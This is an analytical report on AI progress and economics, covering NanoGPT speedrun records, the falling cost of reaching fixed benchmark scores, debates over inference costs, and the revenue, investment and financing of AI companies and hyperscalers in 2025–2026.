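Most developers keep their engineering secret, but the NanoGPT speedrun publishes every improvement. Contestants race to train a model on eight H100s to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's page, they may not change the training or test text but may change almost anything about the model and the software. The first run, in May 2024, reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes.

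By early 2025 the record was three minutes. A run needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of ten billion, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, so most of the 15-fold gain came from learning more from each token. Progress then became much more gradual, with 70 records between May 2025 and the autumn of 2026 reducing the time from 180.8 to 67.6 seconds, an average of 1.4% each. The table shows a sample from the list in Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026), along with the two large jumps that followed.

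| Change | Seconds before | Seconds after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send gradients while still calculating | 179.4 | 178.7 | 0.4% |
| FlashAttention-3 and shorter documents | 168.7 | 163.9 | 2.9% |
| Load the next text in the background | 157.5 | 153.9 | 2.3% |
| Vary the amount of text per step | 134.9 | 132.2 | 2.0% |
| Add a table of token pairs | 104.9 | 99.3 | 5.3% |
| Newer version of PyTorch | 96.8 | 95.7 | 1.1% |
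| Several changes, including a much larger table | 67.6 | 39.9 | 40.9% |
| N-gram hints | 39.9 | 6.7 | 83.2% |

Gains this small are hard to measure. Contestants must normally run their program enough times to show that it reaches the target, but the organisers waived this requirement for changes that affect only speed. Four records set in 2025 turned out to have a loss of about 3.281, probably because an organiser had changed a constant while retiming an earlier record.

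The list also leaves out the failures. djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes dozens of failed experiments before a gain of 0.6 seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents in a related contest, which counts training steps, made about 10,000 runs using 14,000 H200 hours and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

Contestants had set 77 records by March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. One analyst sorted the records by origin with the help of Claude Code. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by a factor of 1.6. The analyst judged most of the changes fairly simple, and those simple changes accounted for a factor of 21. Originality is a matter of judgement, so another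 analyst might divide the credit differently.

A few of the inventions have spread beyond the contest. The third record introduced Muon, an optimiser that evens out the adjustments to each matrix so that a few directions do not dominate. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. In larger models, Muon made some attention scores grow out of control, so Moonshot added a step that limits them.

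*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* acknowledges that other gains may not carry over to large models. In October 2024 the organisers tried the contest's methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the training cost fell from $576 to $233, a 2.5-fold reduction. By then, the small model was training about 3.5 times as fast as at the start.

### Is the jump to 6.7 seconds real progress?

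Herman Brunborg used the server's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in 37 billion tokens of training text. During training and testing, the program looks up the latest tokens in the table and gives the model the most common continuations as hints, and the model learns how much weight to give them.

The hints help most where text repeats. The test set includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation that occur only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. Hints reduce a model's loss on such passages from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the total gain, however, comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

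This counts as progress in language modelling under the contest's definition, because the model and its table together produce the required set of valid probabilities for the test text. Looking things up is also a respectable technique. In 2021, DeepMind showed that a model that could search a large collection of text matched much larger models on some tests.

But the contest limits only time and hardware, and the new record uses far more text and memory, which the rules leave free. The table draws on about 50 times as much text as the model trained on in early 2025, and nearly four times as much as the original 45-minute run. The 37 billion tokens alone would fill 74 gigabytes, about 300 times as much as the original model's parameters, and anyone using the model would need the table too. Contestants had been moving in this direction, first with a table of token pairs and then with one of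 84.6 million rows.

The jump therefore comes mostly from the contest's rules. A model trained for a few seconds has no time to memorise common phrases, so a table that supplies them is extremely useful. A leading model trains on tens of trillions of tokens and has already learned most of those phrases, so it would probably gain much less from the table than the sixfold improvement in the contest. Looking up rare quotations and facts might still be worthwhile, but testing this would require training larger models with and without the table and counting the storage and compute needed to keep and search it.

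## The cost of using AI at a given level of ability

A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. People measure the cost of inference in different ways, and one measure can rise while another falls.

### Price per token, cost per task and cost of a fixed score

The price per token is what a provider charges for a unit of text. The cost per task is that price multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses on the task. The cost of reaching a fixed score is the cost per task of the cheapest model that reaches it. The table shows an invented example.

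| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, first year | $10 | 2,000 | 2 cents | 50% |
| Best model, second year | $5 | 40,000 | 20 cents | 75% |
| Small model, second year | $1 | 2,000 | 0.2 cents | 50% |

The best model's price per token halved, its cost per question rose tenfold, and the cost of scoring 50% fell tenfold.

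Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2, on a setting that limits its reasoning, needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost of reaching that score fell by about two-thirds.

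### How fast the cost of a fixed score has fallen

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Rougher evidence suggests a similar pace since late 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

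They calculate that this is four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell, six times the rate for computation, 18 times the rate for lithium batteries and 54 times the rate for electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples appear to compare the logarithms of the yearly rates. If so, the price of computation fell by a factor of about 1.5 each year, close to the rate for AI chips, and the price of electricity by a factor of only about 1.05.

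The comparison with electricity is inexact because two models with the same test score may differ a lot in usefulness, whereas a kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1973 as in 1900. The AI figures also cover only the first few years of a new product, compared with a century for electricity.

One example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. Based on these rounded prices, the cost fell 750-fold, or at least 80-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would have fallen only about 47-fold, to 0.6 cents.

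Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of about 5× to 10× a year. They took the lowest token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder to see. With natural logarithms, the cost of a given score is multiplied by e^(β₂) each year, so if β₂ is −1.67, the cost falls by a factor of 5.3 each year. The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

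The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a practice version of AIME, an American mathematics contest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the estimate was 4.7, but it was based on only 21 prices and did not rule out that costs had stayed the same or risen.

To separate the causes, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so they cannot charge much more than it costs to run. If prices fall more slowly for these models than for all models, the difference roughly measures how much profit margins are shrinking elsewhere. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper chips, which they put at 30% a year, and attributed the rest to better methods.

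| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice test |
|---|---|---|
| More competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better methods | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total fall per year | 5.3× | 11.7× |

"Methods" includes better data and model designs as well as faster software. The two tests give similar estimates for methods, but the 90% interval for the GPQA figure runs from 1.5× to 6.8×. The gap between open and closed models may have causes other than competition. If companies with closed models improved their methods faster, the calculation would count some of that improvement as competition.

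Earlier estimates of how fast this cost falls ranged from 3.2× to 900× a year. In 2024 Guido Appenzeller, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated a fall of 10× a year. Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues estimated 24.5× a year on one mathematics test and 3.2× on another. In 2025 Epoch AI found falls of 9× to 900× a year, depending on the score a model had to reach. For matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, the fall was 40× a year.

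Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's older estimate used the price per token, so it did not account for the long answers of reasoning models. It also started in an earlier period, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and used far fewer models. Epoch AI now accepts that the older estimate has weaknesses, including that the test questions may have been in some models' training data.

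### Why an average price falls more slowly

A price index for the whole market shows a much slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a scale of ability fitted to 4,605 test scores. Zhu related price to ability across the models on sale each month, then measured how the price at a given ability changed. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given ability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

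The results differ mainly because Zhu's index reflects the whole range of models, while the other studies follow the cheapest. Suppose ten companies sell equally good models for $1 each and one cuts its price to 10 cents. The lowest price falls by 90%, but the average falls by only 9%. Customers who switch to the cheapest suitable model therefore save much more than the fall in the average price.

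Companies rarely cut the prices of models already on sale, and those prices fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the fall in the cost of a given level of ability came when companies released better models at similar prices, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

Zhu's estimate depends on how the ability scale is built. Removing six tests that models may have seen in training barely changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the estimated rate of decline, by more than half in one version. Zhu also found no clear decline in the cost per task. This does not contradict Roodman and Bye, because the data included only 14 of the 87 models that set record low costs in their analysis.

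| Estimate | Measure | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's older estimate | Lowest token price for a fixed score | 2022–2025 | 9× to 900× |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost for a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Lowest cost for a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Zhu | Typical token price at a fixed ability | 2025–2026 | 1.7× |

### Why rates vary by task and threshold

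A score is most expensive when a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye found that the cost then falls 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up. If the rate slowed steadily between these two figures, a newly reached score would become about 140 times cheaper in its first 18 months. The cost in the GPQA example fell by much more than that.

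The cost of reaching an easy target has less room to fall, because a small model can already reach it in a few words. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

The rate of decline also varies by subject. Roodman and Bye found that the cost fell 16× to 19× a year in mathematics and 7× to 10× a year in game puzzles. One plausible reason is that developers have trained their models heavily on mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

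Chance also affects the results. A very cheap model that scores 74% doesn't change the cost of reaching 75%, but a slightly better version could cut that cost tenfold at once. Small models trained on the output of larger ones also tend to do better on tests than in other work, so the cost of useful work may have fallen more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score.

### Where the savings come from

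Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's output, lets providers run smaller, cheaper models. If a 20-billion-parameter model can replace one with 400 billion, each token takes a twentieth of the computation. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures.

Mixture-of-experts models also save computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, though the provider still needs enough memory for all of them. Gundlach and colleagues found that these models offered many of the best combinations of price and score at moderate and high costs. Ordinary models were better value at the lowest scores, perhaps because each expert needs a minimum size to be useful.

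Serving many users at once, known as batching, spreads the cost of a chip among them. An H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model can generate at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. At that speed, if the chip rented for $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $11.60. If 100 users could share the chip without slowing it down, the cost per million tokens would fall to about 12 cents. In practice the saving is smaller because each user's text also takes up memory.

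Caching avoids processing the same text repeatedly. Suppose an agent works in 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, and rereads everything at each step. Without caching, it would process 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Providers often charge about a tenth of the normal price for cached text, which would make the agent's reading about seven times cheaper.

In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model has to read its parameters from memory only once for the whole group, and the provider keeps the guesses up to the first one the large model rejects. If each of k guesses has a probability a of being accepted, the average number of tokens from each check is

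(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each one, speculative decoding produces an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model instead of one. The method helps less when a provider already serves many users at once, because the chip then has little spare arithmetic capacity for checking guesses.

Developers can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. These savings multiply with one another and with the roughly 1.5× yearly gain from cheaper chips. Savings from lower profit margins are harder to repeat, because a company cannot sell below its costs indefinitely.

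### The dispute over the cost of new abilities

A given level of ability can get cheaper even as each new level costs more than the last. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3× to 18× a year. When they held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast, though the difference was much smaller on the other two tests.

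The philosopher Toby Ord divided the gains of an early reasoning model into those from better training and those from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning accounted for 15 of the 24 percentage points gained on GPQA Diamond and 45 of the 49 gained on the AIME practice test. Customers have to pay for longer reasoning every time they use the model, so Ord argues that the most advanced AI could become too expensive to use.

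Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) applied the argument to programming tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching each time horizon by its length to get an hourly cost, which he compared with a human programmer's $120 an hour.

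At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour. They cost much more near the limit of their ability. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from 40 cents to $13, and that of OpenAI's o3 reached $350. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord cautions that the chart covered few models and that METR's costs for some OpenAI models were estimates, which may have been several times too high.

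Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the high cost of a new ability does not last. Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release, and so had not measured how quickly other models could match them at a lower price. If costs fall tenfold a year, a task that first costs $50,000 will cost $500 two years later. But Epoch AI agrees that the first users of a new ability may pay a great deal, and it expects costs to fall more slowly if models can't shrink below a certain size without losing general skills.

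Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how much reinforcement learning can still improve models. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI considers this estimate weak because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because better training algorithms can greatly increase the gain from reinforcement learning.

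Ryan Greenblatt makes a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Longer tasks naturally cost more, whether a model or a person does them. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does a four-hour task for $16. The second task costs four times as much, but if a human costs $120 an hour, both models cost about 3% of the human price. AI becomes less competitive only if that percentage rises. Greenblatt suspected that the percentage had mostly not risen in 2025, but illustrated the argument with invented data.

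METR's records of individual attempts support Greenblatt. When leading models completed tasks near their time horizon, the typical cost was about 3% of a human's, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Time horizons doubled about every three months even when successes counted only if they cost less than 1/32 of the human price. These costs are estimates from token counts and list prices, and the models may have succeeded mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length.

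Ord's hourly cost figures are probably too high. A model's measured time horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the spending limit needed to reach that horizon must also cover those tasks. Dividing this limit by the shorter horizon exaggerates the hourly cost. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours typically cost only $1.29.

GPQA Diamond gives more support to Ord's concern. Its questions have not become longer, so the rising cost of the best scores must come from larger models or more reasoning per question. But 30 cents a question is far less than an expert would charge, so the cost could rise a long way before AI became uncompetitive on such questions.

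### How cheaper use can raise total spending

When something gets cheaper, people often use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total spending rises, as the economist William Stanley Jevons argued about coal in 1865.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, use is proportional to P^(−ε) and total spending to P^(1−ε), where P is the price. Spending therefore rises as the price falls only if ε is greater than one. The table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in price.

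| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* argues that demand for AI is elastic because many tasks need only a good enough model, run thousands of times. For example, a company that would never have paid people to check every contract in its files could have AI do it.

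Total spending has risen. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and more than 20 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. On a smaller scale, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a model through a test had stayed flat or risen, because developers kept releasing larger models that reason for longer.

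None of this measures the elasticity directly. If spending grows 4× a year while the price falls 13×, use must grow 52×, which would imply an elasticity of ln(52)/ln(13), or about 1.5. But models also became more capable and more people learned to use them, which would have increased use even at constant prices. Anthropic also uses much of its compute for research rather than for serving customers. A better test would compare the change in a model's use after a price cut with the change for similar models whose prices stayed the same.

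The elasticity probably varies between uses, partly because tokens are only one of the costs. If an agent's work costs $1 in tokens and $9 in an employee's time to check it, a tenfold fall in the token price lowers the total from $10 to $9.10. That is too little to increase use much unless checking also gets cheaper.

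## User demand, revenue and investment

Cheaper AI raises total spending only if customers find enough new uses for it. Revenue is the best available measure of whether they do, although developers calculate it in different ways.

### Who uses AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was growing rapidly among American consumers and companies, but that most companies used it little or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives thought AI had made their companies more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they thought.

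OpenAI and Anthropic took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information reported by the news site The Decoder. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Token counts measure use more directly than revenue does, but they are hard to compare because reasoning models write long answers and open-weight models can process a lot of text for very little money. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI chose open models. But the share of these models has grown quickly on services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many models and mainly attract heavy users.

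### What a revenue figure measures

Developers usually quote annualised revenue, which Epoch AI defines as recent revenue, such as last month's, extrapolated over a year. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than the revenue it has earned. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, equivalent to $32.6 billion a year, but its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures can be right because its sales grew quickly during those months. The higher figure assumes that customers will keep spending at the latest rate.

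Developers also differ in how they report sales through cloud platforms. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20. A developer that reports gross revenue records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while one that reports net revenue records $80 of revenue. Both end up with $80. Anthropic reports gross revenue and OpenAI reports net (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), so Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks.

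This difference affected share prices in October. News reports had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but Axios reported that it was $20 billion lower, because the first figure had been adjusted to count partner sales in full. AI shares fell (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*), although customers were paying no less than before.

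### Fast growth, then a flat autumn

You and Bye combined the annualised revenue of the two companies:

| Date | OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Yearly growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough for many new customers around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If so, the acceleration may be temporary. ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI's revenue, which grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. The combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, so growth may have been slowing before the autumn,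 but the dates and amounts are too uncertain to be sure.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (summarised in Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). They said existing customers had not increased their spending, largely because GPT-6.2 had disappointed them. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. The company pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses as sources of growth (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*).

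Two flat months at OpenAI are weak evidence about the whole market, because customers may have moved to Anthropic or to cheaper models. But they matter a great deal to OpenAI, which had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter and has planned its spending around growth.

### From users to chip makers

Users pay developers, developers rent computing from cloud companies, and cloud companies buy chips and buildings. Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and is growing about 4× a year, while OpenAI's is growing about 3×. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but its annualised revenue reached that level only in the autumn. Its revenue for the year must therefore be lower, and investors have to pay the difference.

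Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are the four largest hyperscalers, companies that own and run very large data centres. Their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic were paying about $26 billion a quarter at the August rate, an eighth as much.

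This comparison overstates the gap. The hyperscalers are building for future customers, sell AI themselves, and also use data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital expenditure.

Google put about 65% of its technical investment into servers and network equipment and the rest into data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives a similar split for a typical 200-megawatt AI campus: $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion cost is for computing equipment. Much of that equipment money goes to Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers. Adding up "AI revenue" across all these companies would therefore count the same dollars several times.

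### Why the investment totals differ

The research firm TrendForce expects nine companies' capital expenditure to reach $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and to exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives lower figures.

| Estimate | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
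|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion |
| Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | The first four and Oracle | over $800 billion | – |
| TrendForce | The first four, Oracle, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

The difference comes partly from which companies analysts include, and partly from how they treat finance leases, which let a company get equipment at once and pay for it over several years. Fitzgerald counts these leases as capital expenditure, while some other analysts count only cash payments. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. The average Wall Street forecast for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

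Some of the extra money pays for more expensive components rather than more computing. Carollo and colleagues found that prices for memory chips, other data-centre inputs and software had risen enough to raise American inflation.

A rough calculation suggests how large this effect could be. If the computing power sold grows 2.5× a year and price-performance improves 1.49×, spending would grow 1.68× (2.5/1.49), but TrendForce's figures imply 2.06×. Starting from about $465 billion in 2025, growth of 1.68× would give $780 billion in 2026, about $180 billion less than TrendForce expects. Uncertainty in the price-performance figure alone means the gap could be anywhere from $100 billion to $260 billion. Higher component prices could explain much of it, but so could buildings and equipment that companies are buying for later years.

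### How companies pay for it

Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026, and found that operating cash flow grew 23% a year while capital expenditure grew 70%. If these trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

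In that quarter, capital expenditure exceeded operating cash flow at Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Fitzgerald. Epoch AI's trends had suggested this would happen in early 2027 for Google and late 2027 for Meta. A European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale made Google's result worse. Over the previous 12 months, the four largest hyperscalers together had $62 billion of cash left after capital expenditure, 70% less than a year earlier. A company whose capital expenditure exceeds its operating cash flow can still report a profit, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life.

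In January, the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted a shift from cash flow to debt. Alphabet has since raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder. Companies also share the cost with outside investors. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and will rent the buildings when they open. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such deals can put heavy debt on a data centre while the hyperscaler's own debt stays low. In an earlier draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that borrowing often covers 70–80% of the cost of buildings and power equipment.

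AI developers have less cash and a shorter record of repaying loans, so their suppliers help them borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works for Anthropic. Investors promised $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which profits from making them, will cover most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

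Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unprotected investors are also repaid last. Google makes a similar promise for the rent on five data centres, which developers are building for Anthropic with $15.2 billion of loans.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the leading developers soon, since investors agreed to much of this lending before Anthropic's revenue began to grow rapidly. But these promises could fail when lenders need them, because if demand for AI fell far enough for Anthropic to stop paying, Broadcom would probably be losing chip sales as well. Suppliers that buy shares in their customers, as Amazon and Nvidia did with OpenAI, face the same problem.

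Investors distinguish between developers. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Landymore, more than the $62.5 billion maximum in its earlier filing. OpenAI was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

### A break-even calculation

If the nine companies' $957 billion all went to equipment that lasted five years, the cost would be about $191 billion a year. The table shows how other assumptions change this figure.

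| Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Everything lasts five years | $191 billion |
| Five years, with running costs | $214 billion |
| Five years, with running costs and 6% interest | $250 billion |
| Servers last six years and buildings 20, without running costs or interest | $120 billion |

The running costs use Epoch AI's estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At that construction cost, $957 billion would buy about 25 gigawatts. The last row uses Google's split of spending between servers and data centres. Google writes off its servers over six years and its data centres over seven to 40 years.

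You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. That is close to the figure in the first row, but only part of it reaches the owners of data centres. Anthropic spent about 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of the year. If that share applied across the market, covering $214 billion would require about $390 billion of AI revenue, nearly twice the August figure. Revenue would reach that level in about seven months if it tripled each year, or in 20 months if it grew 50% a year.

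These companies invest every year, and TrendForce's figures for 2025 to 2027 add up to about $2.9 trillion, or $584 billion a year when spread over five years. On the same 55% assumption, covering this would take over $1 trillion of AI revenue a year, even without running costs. If revenue tripled each year, it would reach that level in early 2028, around the time the last of these chips came into use. If it grew 50% a year, it would take until late 2030, when many of the chips would be near the end of their five years.

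The true requirement is lower, because some of this equipment earns money from advertising and ordinary cloud services. But the calculation shows that much depends on whether OpenAI's flat autumn is a pause or the start of slower growth. You and Bye argue that a trillion-dollar industry is likely even if models stop improving in August 2027, provided OpenAI and Anthropic are together earning more than $300 billion a year by then.

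### Has investment outrun demand?

Companies that rent out chips report far more demand than they can meet. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* described an industry that was not buying enough compute despite record investment. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that by the autumn, Oracle was using 97.9% of its GPUs and charging 20% more when customers renewed expiring contracts. CoreWeave was largely sold out through 2027 and had $132.5 billion of future revenue under contract. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that this was because of late deliveries from other companies.

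CoreWeave's prices for older chips rose 30–50% in one quarter. Rising prices are better evidence of a shortage than sellers' descriptions of their order books, because customers are paying the higher prices. The increase also suggests that chips may stay useful for longer than five years, at least while computing is scarce.

Many of these customers, however, are AI developers spending investors' money. OpenAI signs contracts for chips and runs them, but its users do not yet pay enough to cover the cost. If investors stopped funding developers, some of the contracts now counted as future revenue might never be paid in full. The light use of AI in most companies fits either view, since it leaves plenty of room for growth but also means that much of the expected demand does not exist yet.

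Some investors have become more cautious. In November, Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower told CNBC that spending on data centres by 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion, rather than the projected $7 trillion. At that point, CoreWeave's shares were down 23% for the year, even after rising 31% in a week, and Oracle's were down 34%. Such swings show how uncertain investors are, but they are weak evidence of how many people will pay for AI in 2028. The hyperscalers still plan to spend more in 2027.

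Past investment booms give some sense of scale. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of American investment in AI data centres between 2025 and 2032, and compares it with earlier projects:

| Investment | Period | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
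| AI data centres | 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% |

The AI figure, which was 2.8% in March, depends on companies completing sites they have only planned. Railway equipment also lasted 20 to 40 years, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. A railway built too early could still be useful when demand caught up, but an AI chip bought five years too early may be worth very little.

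### The effect on the American economy

Investment in data centres and their equipment has had a small effect on American output so far. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which this investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP but raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

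Imports account for most of the difference. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imported goods, which add to investment but not to American production. The rise in share prices had a similar effect to the investment, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the investment and the rise in share prices raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

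*AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% growth over three quarters, which appears far larger than Furman's estimate. The two are not directly comparable, because Apollo adds up a category of spending that includes software, while Furman estimates what would have happened without the boom. In Furman's model, the extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Apollo has a stake in the boom, since its funds led the lending for Anthropic's TPUs.

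Neither estimate measures how much more people produce with AI. Furman sees signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found only a small effect and think most of the recent rise in American productivity began before generative AI spread.

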